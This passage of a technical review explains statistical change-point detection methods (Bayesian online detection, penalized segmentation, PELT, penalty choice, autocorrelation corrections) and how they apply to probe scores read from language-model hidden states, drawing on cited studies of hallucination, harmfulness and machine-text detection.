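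One remedy is to model the dependence between scores. *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) drops the assumption that scores within a segment are independent and uses an autoregressive model, in which each score depends on a fixed number of previous scores. The predictive probability then reflects that high scores tend to follow high scores. Two further versions let the autocorrelation or the variance drift within a segment, so the algorithm doesn't have to treat that drift as a change in mean.

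### Outliers and robust variants

A single extreme score can also trigger a false detection. Suppose that after the first six scores, the probe gives +4 at token 7. The current segment predicts about −1 with a variance near 1, while a new segment predicts 0 with a variance of 5. The +4 is therefore about 3,900 times more likely under a new segment, and even at a hazard of 1/100 the odds favour a change by 40 to 1. If token 8 is back at −1, the odds fall below even again, but by then a live system may have stopped the response.

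Using a noise distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, hardly helps with this problem, as Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018) explain in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*. Whether the method detects a change depends on the ratio of the score's probability under the current segment to its probability under a new one. Heavier tails make an extreme score more probable under both, so the ratio changes little.

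In ordinary Bayesian updating, a score has more influence the further it lies from the prediction. Their solution uses a β-divergence, which makes the influence rise at first and then fall, so a very distant score counts as an outlier. They prove that, with suitable settings, one outlier can never make a change more probable than no change. On a standard benchmark of measurements from a drilled well, the ordinary algorithm's most probable run length fell to zero 145 times, and more than 90% of those would have been false detections. Even with a more careful method of selecting change points, the ordinary algorithm mislabelled eight outliers as changes, while the robust version mislabelled none.

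That version needed up to half a second per observation, too slow for a model that writes dozens of tokens per second. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, found a robust update with a simple closed form that ran more than ten times faster, about as fast as the ordinary algorithm on a one-dimensional series. They tested it on simulated series of 600 points with six changes and 2% outliers:

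| | Share of reported changes that were real | Share of real changes found | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm | 60% | 83% | 1.1 points |
| Robust algorithm | 91% | 88% | 1.6 points |

The averages cover only ten simulations, and the difference in delay is well within the variation between them. The test was also slightly easier than live use, because Altamirano and colleagues computed a tuning value for the method from the full series, including data a live detector would not have seen yet. They report that the results were not very sensitive to this value.

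Choosing a robust detector for probe scores also means deciding what counts as a change. If the score for "this answer is wrong" jumps for one token and then falls back, a robust detector will ignore the jump, even though that token will sometimes be the one that mattered. The guarantee covers isolated outliers, but autocorrelated noise produces runs of high scores that look much more like a new segment.

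### Bagel

Keeping only the few most probable run lengths holds the computation per token constant, but it can discard the true change time. A change time that looks unlikely at first may become the best candidate a few hundred observations later, and a pruned candidate cannot be recovered. Pruning also makes the location of the change look more certain than it is.

Bagel instead merges neighbouring candidate change times into groups and gives each group one estimate of what the series looks like after the change. To decide which neighbours to merge, it multiplies a candidate's probability by the distance between its estimate and its neighbour's, then merges the pair with the smallest product. It can therefore merge two change times with nearly identical estimates even if both are probable. Every change time keeps a share of its group's probability, so the posterior still covers the whole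 series.

In one simulation, Yang and colleagues used a series whose mean shifted at observation 1,000 and let Bagel and the pruning method each keep 50 candidates. They then checked how much probability the exact algorithm gave to each method's 95% range for the change time. Bagel's ranges were off by 0.3 percentage points on average, and the pruning method's by 57. Merging mostly improves this estimate of when the change happened. It had much less effect on detection, with an average delay of 282 observations for both Bagel and the exact algorithm and 306 for pruning.

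Bagel allows at most one change, which lets it handle cases that the run-length algorithm cannot, such as a continuous line that bends. The analyst has to restart it after an alarm. It also assumes independent normal noise, so the problem with duplicated scores remains.

Yang and colleagues' real-data test used the number of tokens generated by requests to a cloud coding service, averaged over five-minute intervals. This measures workload and involves no probe or hidden state. To set the threshold, they simulated six-day series without a change, using noise copied in blocks from the first day, and allowed false alarms in 10% of them. Copying blocks preserves the short-range autocorrelation of the real noise, and the same calibration would work for probe scores. One of the three changes they found took 278 intervals to trigger an alarm because it mainly affected the daily rhythm.

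### Offline segmentation and Forking Paths

The run-length posterior describes only the latest change. Offline Bayesian segmentation computes a posterior over the number of changes and all their positions, so later scores can raise or lower the probability of a change that looked convincing at first.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, an early example of offline change-point detection on generated text, Eric Bigelow and colleagues used the distribution of resampled answers as their signal. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write one response to a question, always choosing the most probable token. At each position, they took up to ten alternative tokens with at least a 5% probability and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers, which they weighted by probability to get a distribution over answers at every token. This required generating about a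 million tokens per response.

They measured the Euclidean distance between each distribution and the one at the start of the response to get a single series. They then fitted a model of straight-line segments, each with its own level and slope, using BEAST, a program that samples from the posterior. They counted a response as having a change if the probability of at least one change was more than nine times the probability of none.

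| Task | What the model had to do | Responses with a change |
|---|---|---|
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions from many subjects | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% |
| GSM8k | Solve maths problems with free answers | 27% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story towards one of two endings | 7% |
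| CoinFlip | Track which way up a coin is | 0% |

Most tasks had only about 30 questions, so the 30% for AQuA represents nine responses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. In one HotpotQA response, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote the name of another actress, Mia Sara. Nearly all continuations from that point gave Mia Sara as the answer. In LastLetter, the distribution of outcomes often stayed spread out until the model began to write the answer. A change there is real, but it may reflect little more than the model starting to write its answer.

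The ratio of nine that Bigelow and colleagues call a Bayes factor is, as they write it, the posterior odds. The two are equal only if a change and no change were equally likely beforehand. In the invented series, the Bayes factor for a change somewhere, averaged over the eleven possible places, is 19, but the posterior odds depend on the prior. They are 2.1 at a hazard of 1/100, which would fail the test, and 23 at 1/10, which would pass.

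The percentages also depend on manual adjustments. BEAST rescales each series before fitting, so it can mistake tiny fluctuations for changes when the answer distribution barely moves. Bigelow and colleagues report a high rate of false positives in such cases. To address this, they tuned a noise setting by hand and added a little random noise to every series. They also chose the distance measure whose results agreed best with their own judgement of where the changes were.

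Reducing the distribution to one number can hide a change. Suppose a question has three possible answers, all equally likely at the start. Certainty in answer A and certainty in answer B are both at distance 0.82 from the starting distribution, so the series stays flat if the model switches from one to the other halfway through. Conversely, a distribution that drifts away and returns to where it began can produce two changes.

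A single token may also have mattered even when the series is flat. In a second analysis, Bigelow and colleagues checked whether alternative tokens would have led to very different answers. Responses in which this was likely were as likely as others to contain a change point. Bigelow and colleagues suggest testing whether hidden states can predict these changes, because if they can, most of the resampling could be avoided.

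## How does penalized segmentation work, and how should the penalty be chosen?

Penalized segmentation is an offline method that compares all the ways of cutting the series into segments and returns the one with the lowest total of fitting error plus a fixed penalty β for each change point. A single search can find several change points, and the analyst needs no prior on how often they occur. However, the analyst has to choose β, which matters as much as the hazard does in the Bayesian method.

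### The objective

If m breaks cut the series into m + 1 segments, the method minimises

C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + C(segment m + 1) + βm

where C is the cost function, which is lower for more uniform segments. For a change in mean, C adds up the squared distances between the scores and their segment's own mean, then divides by the noise variance. Apart from a constant, this is minus twice the log-likelihood for normal noise, and most standard penalties assume that scale. β is necessary because an extra break never raises this cost. Without it, a break after every token would fit perfectly.

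The twelve scores of the invented series average 0 and have a noise variance of 1, so with no break the cost is the sum of their squares, 21.3. A break after token 6 gives segment means of −1 and +1 and lowers the cost to 9.3, a reduction of 12.0. A common penalty is 2 ln n, about 5.0 for twelve scores, so the method accepts the break. The offline CUSUM statistic for that split is about 3.5, and its square equals the reduction in cost, so for a single change the two methods are the same test.

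The table gives the best segmentation for each number of breaks.

| Breaks | Positions (after token) | Cost | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 21.3 | |
| 1 | 6 | 9.3 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 6, 11 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6, 10, 11 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 6, 9, 10, 11 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

Any β between 2.03 and 12.0 gives one break, after token 6, which disappears once β exceeds 12.0. If β falls below 2.03, a second break appears and puts the last score, 2.3, in a segment of its own.

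### Optimal partitioning and PELT

A series of 1,000 tokens has more than 10^300 possible segmentations, too many to check one by one. Optimal partitioning avoids this with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones. If the last break comes after token s, the best segmentation of everything up to s does not depend on what follows. Let F(t) be the lowest penalized cost for the first t tokens. Then

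F(t) = min over s < t of [ F(s) + C(s+1 … t) + β ], with F(0) = −β

where the starting value cancels the β that the first segment would otherwise add. The algorithm computes F(1), F(2) and so on, storing the best s each time, and finally reads the breaks backwards from the end of the series.

On the invented series with β = 5.0, the best segmentation of the first seven tokens has no break. Once token 8 is included, a break after token 6 gives a lower total than no break, 9.5 against 10.2. By token 12, the totals are 14.2 with that break and 21.3 without it. A break after token 7 would give 15.1, which is close to the best total, but the output contains only the best segmentation.

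Each new token requires a comparison with every earlier s, so the total work grows with the square of the length. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, reduced it with PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time. At token t, PELT permanently discards any candidate s for which

F(s) + C(s+1 … t) ≥ F(t)

This pruning is safe because splitting a segment never raises its cost. At any later token, moving the last break from s to t gives a total that is at least as low, so s can never be the only best choice. In the example, the candidate s = 0 (no break) meets the condition at token 12, where the left side is 16.3 and the right side is 14.2. With β fixed, no continuation of the series could make "no break" the best choice again. Pruning removes only candidates that cannot improve the result, so PELT returns the same segmentation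 as the full search.

Killick and colleagues prove that PELT's expected running time grows linearly with n under certain conditions, the main one being that the number of changes grows in proportion to n. They note that this condition is natural when the extra data come from observing a process for longer, but not when they come from sampling the same period more finely. A probe series in which the answer settles once has few changes however long the response is. PELT then prunes little, and its running time approaches the quadratic worst case given in *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014). This hardly matters for one response, because running totals of the scores and their squares make each segment cost quick to compute.

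### Choosing the penalty

#### Information criteria

Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014) list three popular formulas for the penalty β in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems*. Akaike's criterion (AIC) sets β = 2p, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets β = p ln n, and the Hannan–Quinn criterion sets β = 2p ln ln n, where p is the number of parameters that an extra break adds. A change in mean adds a new mean and a location, so p = 2, and the penalties for the invented series are 4.0, 5.0 and 3.6. All three give the single break after token 6. If an analyst counted only the new mean, p would be 1, and AIC's penalty of 2.0 would be just low enough to add the second break after token 11.

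The usual derivation of BIC fails because a break's location is not a continuous parameter, which is also why the chi-square theory fails for the offline CUSUM statistic. Nancy Zhang and David Siegmund derived a modified BIC for this case in 2007. For known noise variance, its total penalty for m breaks is 3m ln n plus the sum of ln(n_i/n) over the segments, where n_i is the length of segment i. The penalty for the break after token 6 is 6.1, so the modified BIC also accepts that break. Because the penalty depends on where the breaks are, a single β per break does not reproduce it exactly.

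All of these formulas assume a particular noise model, usually independent normal scores. Haynes and colleagues warn that the number of breaks can be too high or too low when the model is wrong. For probe scores, even the variance is uncertain. If the true variance is 4 and the analyst assumes 1, every reduction in cost is calculated as four times too large, which has the same effect as dividing β by four. Estimating the variance from the whole series makes the reductions too small, because the estimate includes the shift itself. For the invented series, the estimate would be 1.9 instead of 1, and the reduction would shrink from 12.0 to 6.2. Autocorrelated scores also need a larger β, scaled to their long-run variance.

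#### Scanning all penalties

Instead of fixing β in advance, an analyst can compute the best segmentation for every β in a range. Haynes and colleagues do this efficiently with an algorithm known as CROPS. The number of breaks can only fall as β rises, so if two penalties give the same number, every penalty between them does too. If they give different numbers, CROPS computes the β at which the two segmentations have equal total cost,

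β = (cost with fewer breaks − cost with more breaks) / (difference in the number of breaks)

and runs PELT again there, continuing until it has found all the switching points. In one of their examples, every β from 8.2 to 9.2 gives eight breaks, while no value of β gives nine, eleven or twelve. The invented series also skips a number. The fourth break lowers the cost slightly more than the third, so the best segmentation jumps from two breaks to four when β falls below 1.12.

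The analyst then plots cost against the number of breaks and looks for the elbow, the point after which extra breaks reduce the cost only slightly. For the invented series, the elbow is clearly at one break. This method relies on real changes reducing the cost far more than noise does. A probe score that drifts gradually may produce a smooth curve with no obvious elbow, and nobody can inspect such plots consistently for thousands of responses. Getting the same segmentation over a wide range of β is still useful evidence that a break does not depend on a finely tuned penalty.

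#### Calibration and labelled breaks

The analyst can calibrate β, like CUSUM's threshold, on responses known to contain no change. For each response, the analyst finds the smallest β that leaves no break, which is 12.0 for the invented series. Setting β at the 95th percentile of these values makes the method report a break in about 5% of such responses. This needs no noise model, but the clean responses have to match the new ones in length, subject and style.

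Finding clean responses is the difficult part of calibrating β for a probe. A response with a correct answer may still contain shifts in the score, for example where it moves from prose to algebra. Including such responses raises β and hides smaller changes of interest, but removing them because their scores shift makes the calibration circular.

An analyst who has series with labelled breaks can instead learn β from them. For each series, a range of penalties gives the right number of breaks, such as 2.03 to 12.0 for the invented series, and the analyst picks a value that falls inside as many of these ranges as possible. This assumes that the labels mark the change the probe is meant to find. Annotators see only the text, so they might mark the sentence that states an error, even if the hidden states changed earlier.

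### Minimum segment length and the cost function

A minimum segment length prevents the method from isolating single extreme scores. For instance, requiring at least two tokens per segment would rule out the break after token 11. But a minimum also prevents the method from isolating real changes that are shorter than the minimum. The hallucinated spans in Itkin's test averaged about 11 tokens, so the method couldn't isolate most of them with a minimum of 20.

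The minimum matters most when the cost function allows the variance to change. Haynes and colleagues give this cost for a segment of length L with its own mean and variance:

L × [ ln(average squared distance from the segment mean) + 1 ]

A segment of one token has an average squared distance of zero, so its cost is minus infinity. A segment of two tokens can also have a very low cost. If neighbouring scores happen to be 0.30 and 0.31, their cost is about −19, while two typical scores with a variance of 1 have a cost of about 2. That difference exceeds the penalty for two breaks, so the method would report a segment only because two scores were nearly equal.

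For a change in slope, the cost is the squared distance from a fitted line. Ordinary dynamic programming works if each segment's line is fitted separately, but the lines can then jump at the breaks. Requiring them to meet makes each segment's fit depend on its neighbour's, so the simple recursion no longer applies. *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) keeps the recursion but replaces the normal model with a nonparametric cost, which assumes no particular shape for the distribution of scores. The penalty β must still be chosen in advance.

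A kernel cost can also detect changes in the whole distribution. It compares every pair of scores in a segment with a similarity function, usually one that is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. A segment has a low cost if its scores are similar. Each score adds at most 1 to the total cost, so a penalty designed for squared errors has no particular meaning here.

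The choice of method can move a break a long way. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) measured the gap in log-perplexity between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences across training checkpoints rather than generated tokens. Log-perplexity is lower for text to which the model assigns higher probability. For one type of sentence, a kernel cost put the change at training step 8,200, while a comparison of means put it at step 30,000. For another type, the kernel cost put it at step 9,750 and the comparison of means at step 350.

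This disagreement may come more from how Manna and colleagues compare means than from the kernel. Their comparison omits the square-root factor that corrects for noise in short segments, and this omission favours splits near the ends. Without that factor, the best split of the invented series would be after token 11, where the means differ by 2.5, instead of after token 6, where they differ by 2.0.

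### Binary segmentation and its variants

Binary segmentation finds the best single split of the whole series and accepts it if the reduction in cost exceeds β, or equivalently if the CUSUM statistic exceeds a threshold. It then repeats the search on each side until no split passes. The amount of computation grows only as n ln n. Killick and colleagues found it faster than PELT but substantially less accurate in their tests.

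Binary segmentation's weakness is that it looks for only one change at a time and never reconsiders a split. Suppose a score is at 0 for 100 tokens, at 1 for the next 30 and back at 0 for another 100, with a noise variance of 1. Ignoring the noise, the two correct breaks together lower the cost by 26.1. The penalty is 2 ln n, or 10.9, per break and 21.8 for both, so PELT would accept them. But the best single split lowers the cost by only 3.0, so binary segmentation would stop without reporting a change. A probe score could follow this pattern when a reasoning trace includes a temporary period of doubt.

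Piotr Fryzlewicz's wild binary segmentation, from 2014, also searches many random intervals and accepts the split with the largest CUSUM statistic. In this example, an interval from token 71 to token 130 would contain 30 scores at each level, and splitting it in the middle would lower the cost by 15.0, enough to pass. Some random intervals contain several changes. Narrowest-over-threshold, which Fryzlewicz later developed with Rafal Baranowski and Yining Chen, takes the shortest interval whose statistic passes the threshold, because a short interval is more likely to contain just one change. Like β, the threshold has to suit the noise, and a break that passes it is not necessarily statistically significant.

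### Tests on text with known boundaries

Researchers need to know the true boundaries to measure localization accuracy, and for probe scores they rarely do. Studies of authorship can create known boundaries by combining human and machine writing. Li, Zhu and colleagues (*Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, 2026) took 100 human documents from each of three collections and had a language model write part of each, with one change of author at a random position. They scored every sentence with a machine-text detector and applied narrowest-over-threshold to the series of scores.

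Short sentences have noisier scores, so they also tried a weighted CUSUM that gives noisy scores less weight. Their theory sets each weight to the inverse of the score's variance. They prove that with these weights, the worst-case localization error is within a constant factor of the smallest that any method could achieve using the same scores. In one set of experiments, they instead used powers of the sentence length as weights. This kind of weighting would also suit probe scores averaged over sentences of different lengths.

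The table gives their results as WindowDiff scores. WindowDiff slides a window along the document and averages the difference between the numbers of true and reported boundaries inside it, so a perfect segmentation scores zero.

| Method | WikiQA | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted change-point method | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Unweighted change-point method | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Classifying each sentence separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
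| TextTiling, which looks for changes of topic | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Both change-point methods did far better than separate classification on news and stories. But TextTiling's WindowDiff on stories was only slightly worse than theirs, even though its average count error shows that it reported no boundaries in these tests. When Li, Zhu and colleagues varied the threshold on stories that GPT-5-mini had partly written, the highest threshold gave the best WindowDiff, 0.29, but missed nearly every boundary. So a low WindowDiff is weak evidence of accurate localization unless the number of reported boundaries is also about right.

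With the same threshold rule, the weighted method overestimated the number of breaks by an average of 2.6 on the stories and underestimated it by an average of 2.7 on real documents people had written with GPT-3's help. It did better in a token-level test with 100 machine-written tokens, where its average count was off by 0.2. Classifying each token from a 20-token window produced about 91 too many boundaries.

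#### How much the penalty matters

*LA-CPD* provides a more direct test of the penalty. It uses dynamic programming with a minimum segment length of six sentences, and chooses the number of breaks by minimising

n ln(R/n) + 4r(m + 1)

where R is the remaining squared error, weighted by sentence length, and r is a multiplier tuned on labelled documents. The logarithm removes the need to know the noise variance. The default, r = 2.5, charges 10 per break. With equal weights, the break in the invented series would improve the fit term by 9.97, so LA-CPD would narrowly reject it.

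The test set had 1,000 documents, each with zero to three changes of author. The table shows the effect of changing only the multiplier. The span score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the method recovered the machine-written passages.

| Charge per break | WindowDiff (lower is better) | Span score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.321 | 0.614 |
| 8 | 0.267 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 0.231 | 0.600 |
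| 12 | 0.244 | 0.544 |

The best penalty depends on the goal. A low penalty recovers slightly more of the passages, while a higher one gives a more accurate set of boundaries.

Giving the method the true number of boundaries, but not their positions, raised the span score from 0.600 to 0.736. On question-answering texts that Claude had continued, it raised the score from 0.040 to 0.918. The sentence scores evidently contained enough information to locate those boundaries, but the tuned penalty did not transfer to the new texts. A β tuned on one model's probe scores could fail in the same way on another's, and the failure would go unnoticed without labels.

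#### Partly watermarked text

In *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, Li, Liu and Li (2025) looked for boundaries between watermarked and ordinary text. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the model's provider adds with a secret key. For each token, they tested a window of about 20 surrounding tokens against the real key and 99 random ones. This gave a series of p-values, close to 0 in watermarked passages and spread evenly between 0 and 1 elsewhere.

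They then searched for changes in the distribution of these p-values, using binary segmentation on a fixed set of intervals and the narrowest-over-threshold rule. They set the cut-off for a break by resampling the series in blocks of 20, because neighbouring windows share most of their tokens. Yang and colleagues took a similar approach when they copied blocks of noise to calibrate Bagel.

The four designs started from 500 watermarked tokens and had these boundaries:

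- no change, to measure false positives
- one change near token 251, after inserting ordinary text
- two changes, at tokens 201 and 301, after replacing the text between them
- four changes, at tokens 101 and 201 and near 301 and 401, after doing both

Li, Liu and Li ran each design 100 times and measured accuracy with the Rand index, the share of token pairs that the true and estimated segmentations both put in the same segment or both put in different segments. For a 500-token text with one change in the middle, an estimated break 20 tokens off would score 0.92, and reporting no break would score 0.50. Giving more weight to tokens to which the model had assigned low probability, which carry more of the watermark, improved the index in all three designs with changes. The segmentation step was the same throughout, so the improvement came from better scores, as did most of the improvement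 in Itkin's hallucination test.

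## How does noise in probe scores create false breaks?

The penalties and thresholds in the previous sections mostly assume that, between changes, scores vary independently around a fixed level with constant variance. Probe scores violate this assumption in several ways, and a method that doesn't account for them tends to report changes where none occurred.

### What the noise looks like

Some of the variation in probe scores comes from the type of token. Suppose a probe averages +0.5 on digits and −1 on words. In prose with 10% digits, the mean score is −0.85, and in algebra with 60% digits it is −0.10. The gap between digits and words only adds variance while the mix stays the same, but a switch from prose to algebra raises the mean by 0.75, even though the average for each type of token hasn't changed.

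Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested seven reasoning models (one Llama, four Qwen3 and two Gemma-4) and found that the score from a probe reading only the latest token changed by an average of 0.26 between consecutive tokens, on the probability scale. The equivalent change in log-odds depends on the starting score. Going from 0.50 to 0.76 adds 1.2, while going from 0.70 to 0.96 adds 2.3.

The same single-token readings were also poor at predicting whether the final response would be harmful. Over 28 combinations of model and training data, last-token probes had an average AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 91.3% for average pooling and 92.5% for max pooling. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Part of this gap comes from the training data, since probes trained on the models' own responses averaged 85.5%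 for the last token and 96.0% for max pooling. AUROC only measures how well a probe ranks whole responses, so a high value doesn't show that the score moves at the right token.

Isolated spikes cause false breaks in pairs, because a segmentation method needs two breaks to isolate a spike in the middle of a response. With a penalty of 2 ln n per break, the two breaks add 27.6 in total for a 1,000-token response, so a spike more than about 5.3 standard deviations high is enough to produce them. Normally distributed noise produces a spike that large about once in seven million tokens, but noise with heavier tails can produce such spikes regularly.

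The variance may also change along the response. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) studied token scores from machine-text detectors, which are text statistics rather than probe scores, and found that differences between neighbouring scores were largest near the start of a text and then settled. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason. For a simplified one-layer transformer, it derives an upper limit on these differences that gets smaller at later positions. If a probe behaved similarly, with a variance of 4 in the first 100 tokens and 1 in the next 900, the average variance would be 1.3. A method that used this average would overstate the improvement in fit from each break in the opening about threefold, so most of its false breaks would come there.

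Slow drift can also produce a break. If the score rises evenly by one standard deviation over 1,000 tokens, a break in the middle lowers the cost by about 62, far more than the penalty of 13.8.

Finally, nearby scores are correlated because they share context. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, few of them active at any one token. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a feature's direction stays in the hidden states after the token that activated the feature. Features from earlier tokens also helped to reconstruct later hidden states, but not when those features came from shuffled documents.

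*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured this correlation as the average dot product between standardised hidden states at two positions. In the open model Gemma 2 9B, the correlation faded more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Removing persistent features reduced it significantly, while removing a non-persistent feature did not. A probe reads only one direction in the hidden state, so its score's autocorrelation can be higher or lower than this average and should be measured directly.

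### How autocorrelation changes the penalty

The simplest model of correlated noise is first-order autoregression, usually written AR(1):

e_t = ρ e_{t−1} + u_t

where u_t is new independent noise at each token. Two noise values k tokens apart then have a correlation of ρ^k. If each has variance σ², the sum of n of them has variance

σ² [ n + 2(n−1)ρ + 2(n−2)ρ² + … ]

because every pair contributes its covariance twice. For a long series this is close to nσ²(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …). Since ρ + ρ² + … adds up to ρ/(1−ρ), the variance of the sum is about

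nσ² × (1+ρ)/(1−ρ)

The quantity σ²(1+ρ)/(1−ρ) is the long-run variance. It replaces σ² wherever a method compares averages of many scores.

| ρ | Factor | Independent scores worth the same as 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.94 | 32 | 3 |

The last row uses the correlation between neighbouring scores that Itkin found in his hallucination detector.

At ρ = 0.5, the standard correction multiplies the penalty by 3. For the invented series of twelve scores, this raises the penalty from 2 ln n, about 5.0, to 14.9, so the 12.0 reduction in cost no longer justifies a break. But the factor of 3 is accurate only for long segments. With six scores on each side of the break, the exact factor is about 2.0, which would give a penalty of about 10.0, and the reduction would still narrowly exceed it. For short segments, an analyst can avoid this error by simulating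 the noise instead of using the formula.

Ignoring the correction makes false breaks much more common in long responses. For a single split chosen in advance in a 1,000-token response with no change, the reduction in cost exceeds the penalty of 13.8 about once in 5,000 responses if the noise is independent, but about once in 31 if ρ = 0.5. Searching over all splits gives many more chances to find a false break.

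AR(1) also assumes that correlation fades exponentially. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that data with a hierarchical structure, such as topics made of paragraphs made of sentences, typically produce correlations that fade more slowly, as a power of the distance. The true factor is 1 plus twice the sum of the correlations at every distance, so an estimate based only on neighbouring tokens can be far too small. If the correlations fade slowly enough, the sum grows without limit and no fixed factor is large enough.

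### Telling a real shift from autocorrelation

To correct for autocorrelation, an analyst must estimate ρ, but a real shift makes the estimate too high. For example, suppose a long series has independent noise of variance 1 and a mean that moves from −1 to +1 halfway through. Its overall mean is 0 and its overall variance is 2, half from the noise and half from the shift. Neighbouring scores are nearly always on the same side of the shift, so their covariance is about 1. The estimated ρ is therefore about 1/2, although the true value is 0.

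The inflated variance and the inflated ρ together multiply the penalty by 2 × 3 = 6. If we ignore the noise, the shift lowers the cost by n, the number of tokens, while the penalty is 12 ln n. The response would need about 46 tokens for the method to detect the break, even though the shift is two standard deviations.

*Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) explains that finding the changes requires ρ, but estimating ρ requires knowing the changes. It uses a robust estimator based on differences between scores, from earlier work by Chakar and colleagues. Under AR(1) with a constant mean, the variance of s_{t+2} − s_t is (1+ρ) times the variance of s_{t+1} − s_t, so their ratio gives ρ. A shift affects only the one or two differences that straddle it. Those few differences hardly change a variance estimate based on a median, so the estimate of ρ for the imagined series is close to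 the correct value of 0.

*Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) fits a model in which the level can jump at a change point and drift in small random steps between changes, while the noise follows AR(1). The fit uses differences between observations up to 15 steps apart. The paper's algorithm, DeCAFS, then finds the segmentation that minimizes a penalized objective. PELT can't solve this problem because correlated noise links the segments on either side of a break.

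In simulations without drift, raising the penalty worked surprisingly well up to a ρ of about 0.5. At higher values of ρ, DeCAFS was the most accurate method, except in series without any change, where another method with a stricter default penalty gave fewer false positives.

Strong autocorrelation can make an abrupt shift easier to find. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated 80 scores with a variance of 1 and a shift of 2, and detection was hardest at intermediate values of ρ. When ρ is close to 1, the noise changes little between neighbouring tokens, so an abrupt shift stands out. At ρ = 0.95, the difference between neighbouring scores has a standard deviation of only 0.32, less than a sixth of the shift. A method that raises the penalty by the long-run factor, here 39, discards this evidence. But autocorrelation helps only when the shift is abrupt and the noise is smooth, and pooling the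 scores smooths both.

#### Online detection

An online detector can remove the correlation by whitening the scores, replacing each score s_t with s_t − ρs_{t−1}. At ρ = 0.95, a lasting shift of 2 raises the first whitened score by 2 and every later one by 0.1. A one-token spike of 2 also raises the first whitened score by 2, but lowers the next by 1.9. An ordinary detector is designed for a mean that stays at its new value, so it makes poor use of this pattern.

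*An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) includes the correlation between scores, ρ, in the likelihood ratio. When ρ was known and the correlation was strong, this test detected changes faster than the ordinary method, which ignores correlation, on either the original or whitened scores. When they estimated ρ from a short stretch without changes, the test was slower than the ordinary method on the original scores. To account for the uncertainty in this estimate, they set the threshold by simulating series without a change, re-estimating the noise model in each one, and recording the largest value of the statistic.

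Fan and colleagues also tested the detectors on three series of telecommunications data, each with about 800,000 measurements. They set every detector to target a 1% chance of a false alarm in a million observations. In one series, the ordinary detector reported 889 changes and theirs reported 4,030. Nobody had labelled the true changes, so the extra reports may not all be real, but the ordinary detector needed a much higher threshold to meet the target, which hides small changes. Fan and colleagues estimated their noise model from 1,000 observations. Many responses are shorter than that, so someone monitoring a probe would have to estimate ρ from other responses and assume that it applies to the one being monitored.

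#### Drift and long memory

Models that estimate drift and autocorrelation together can still confuse the two. Romano and colleagues simulated series with no change points whose level followed a slow sine wave. In about half of them, the fitted model included only autocorrelation and no drift, which increased false positives. They also warn that a level with large random steps produces data much like those from a constant level with strong autocorrelation.

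A shift in mean can also resemble noise with a very long memory. *Robust Discrimination between Long-Range Dependence and a Change in Mean* (Gerstenberger, 2018) presents a test to tell the two apart. The test estimates where the change would be, then examines the series before and after that point. Like the Wilcoxon test, it uses the order of the scores instead of their size, so it is robust to outliers.

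Using a single ρ for a whole response also assumes that the dependence stays the same throughout. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes a check that compares a token's hidden state with those 5 to 20 positions earlier. If the process is stationary, the pattern of similarities should be the same at every position.

### Finding the location is not the same as controlling false alarms

Kokoszka and Leipus (1998) proved in *Change-point in the mean of dependent observations* that a family of CUSUM-type estimators of a change's location is consistent under weak assumptions about the dependence. This means that, if there is a change, the estimate of its position within the series becomes more accurate as the series grows. Because the result assumes that a change exists, it does not justify ignoring autocorrelation when researchers use the ordinary offline CUSUM to test for one.

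Estimating where a change occurred often doesn't require the long-run variance. The estimate is the split with the highest CUSUM value, and dividing every value by the same number doesn't change which split is highest. But deciding whether a change occurred at all depends on the height of the peak, and the threshold for that height depends on the long-run variance. At ρ = 0.5, an uncorrected test uses a threshold that is too low by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The location estimator also returns a token for every response, even when nothing changed, so a theorem proving that it is consistent doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

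### How pooling creates and moves breaks

Pooling makes probe scores smoother and more predictive, but it also changes what a later change-point test detects.

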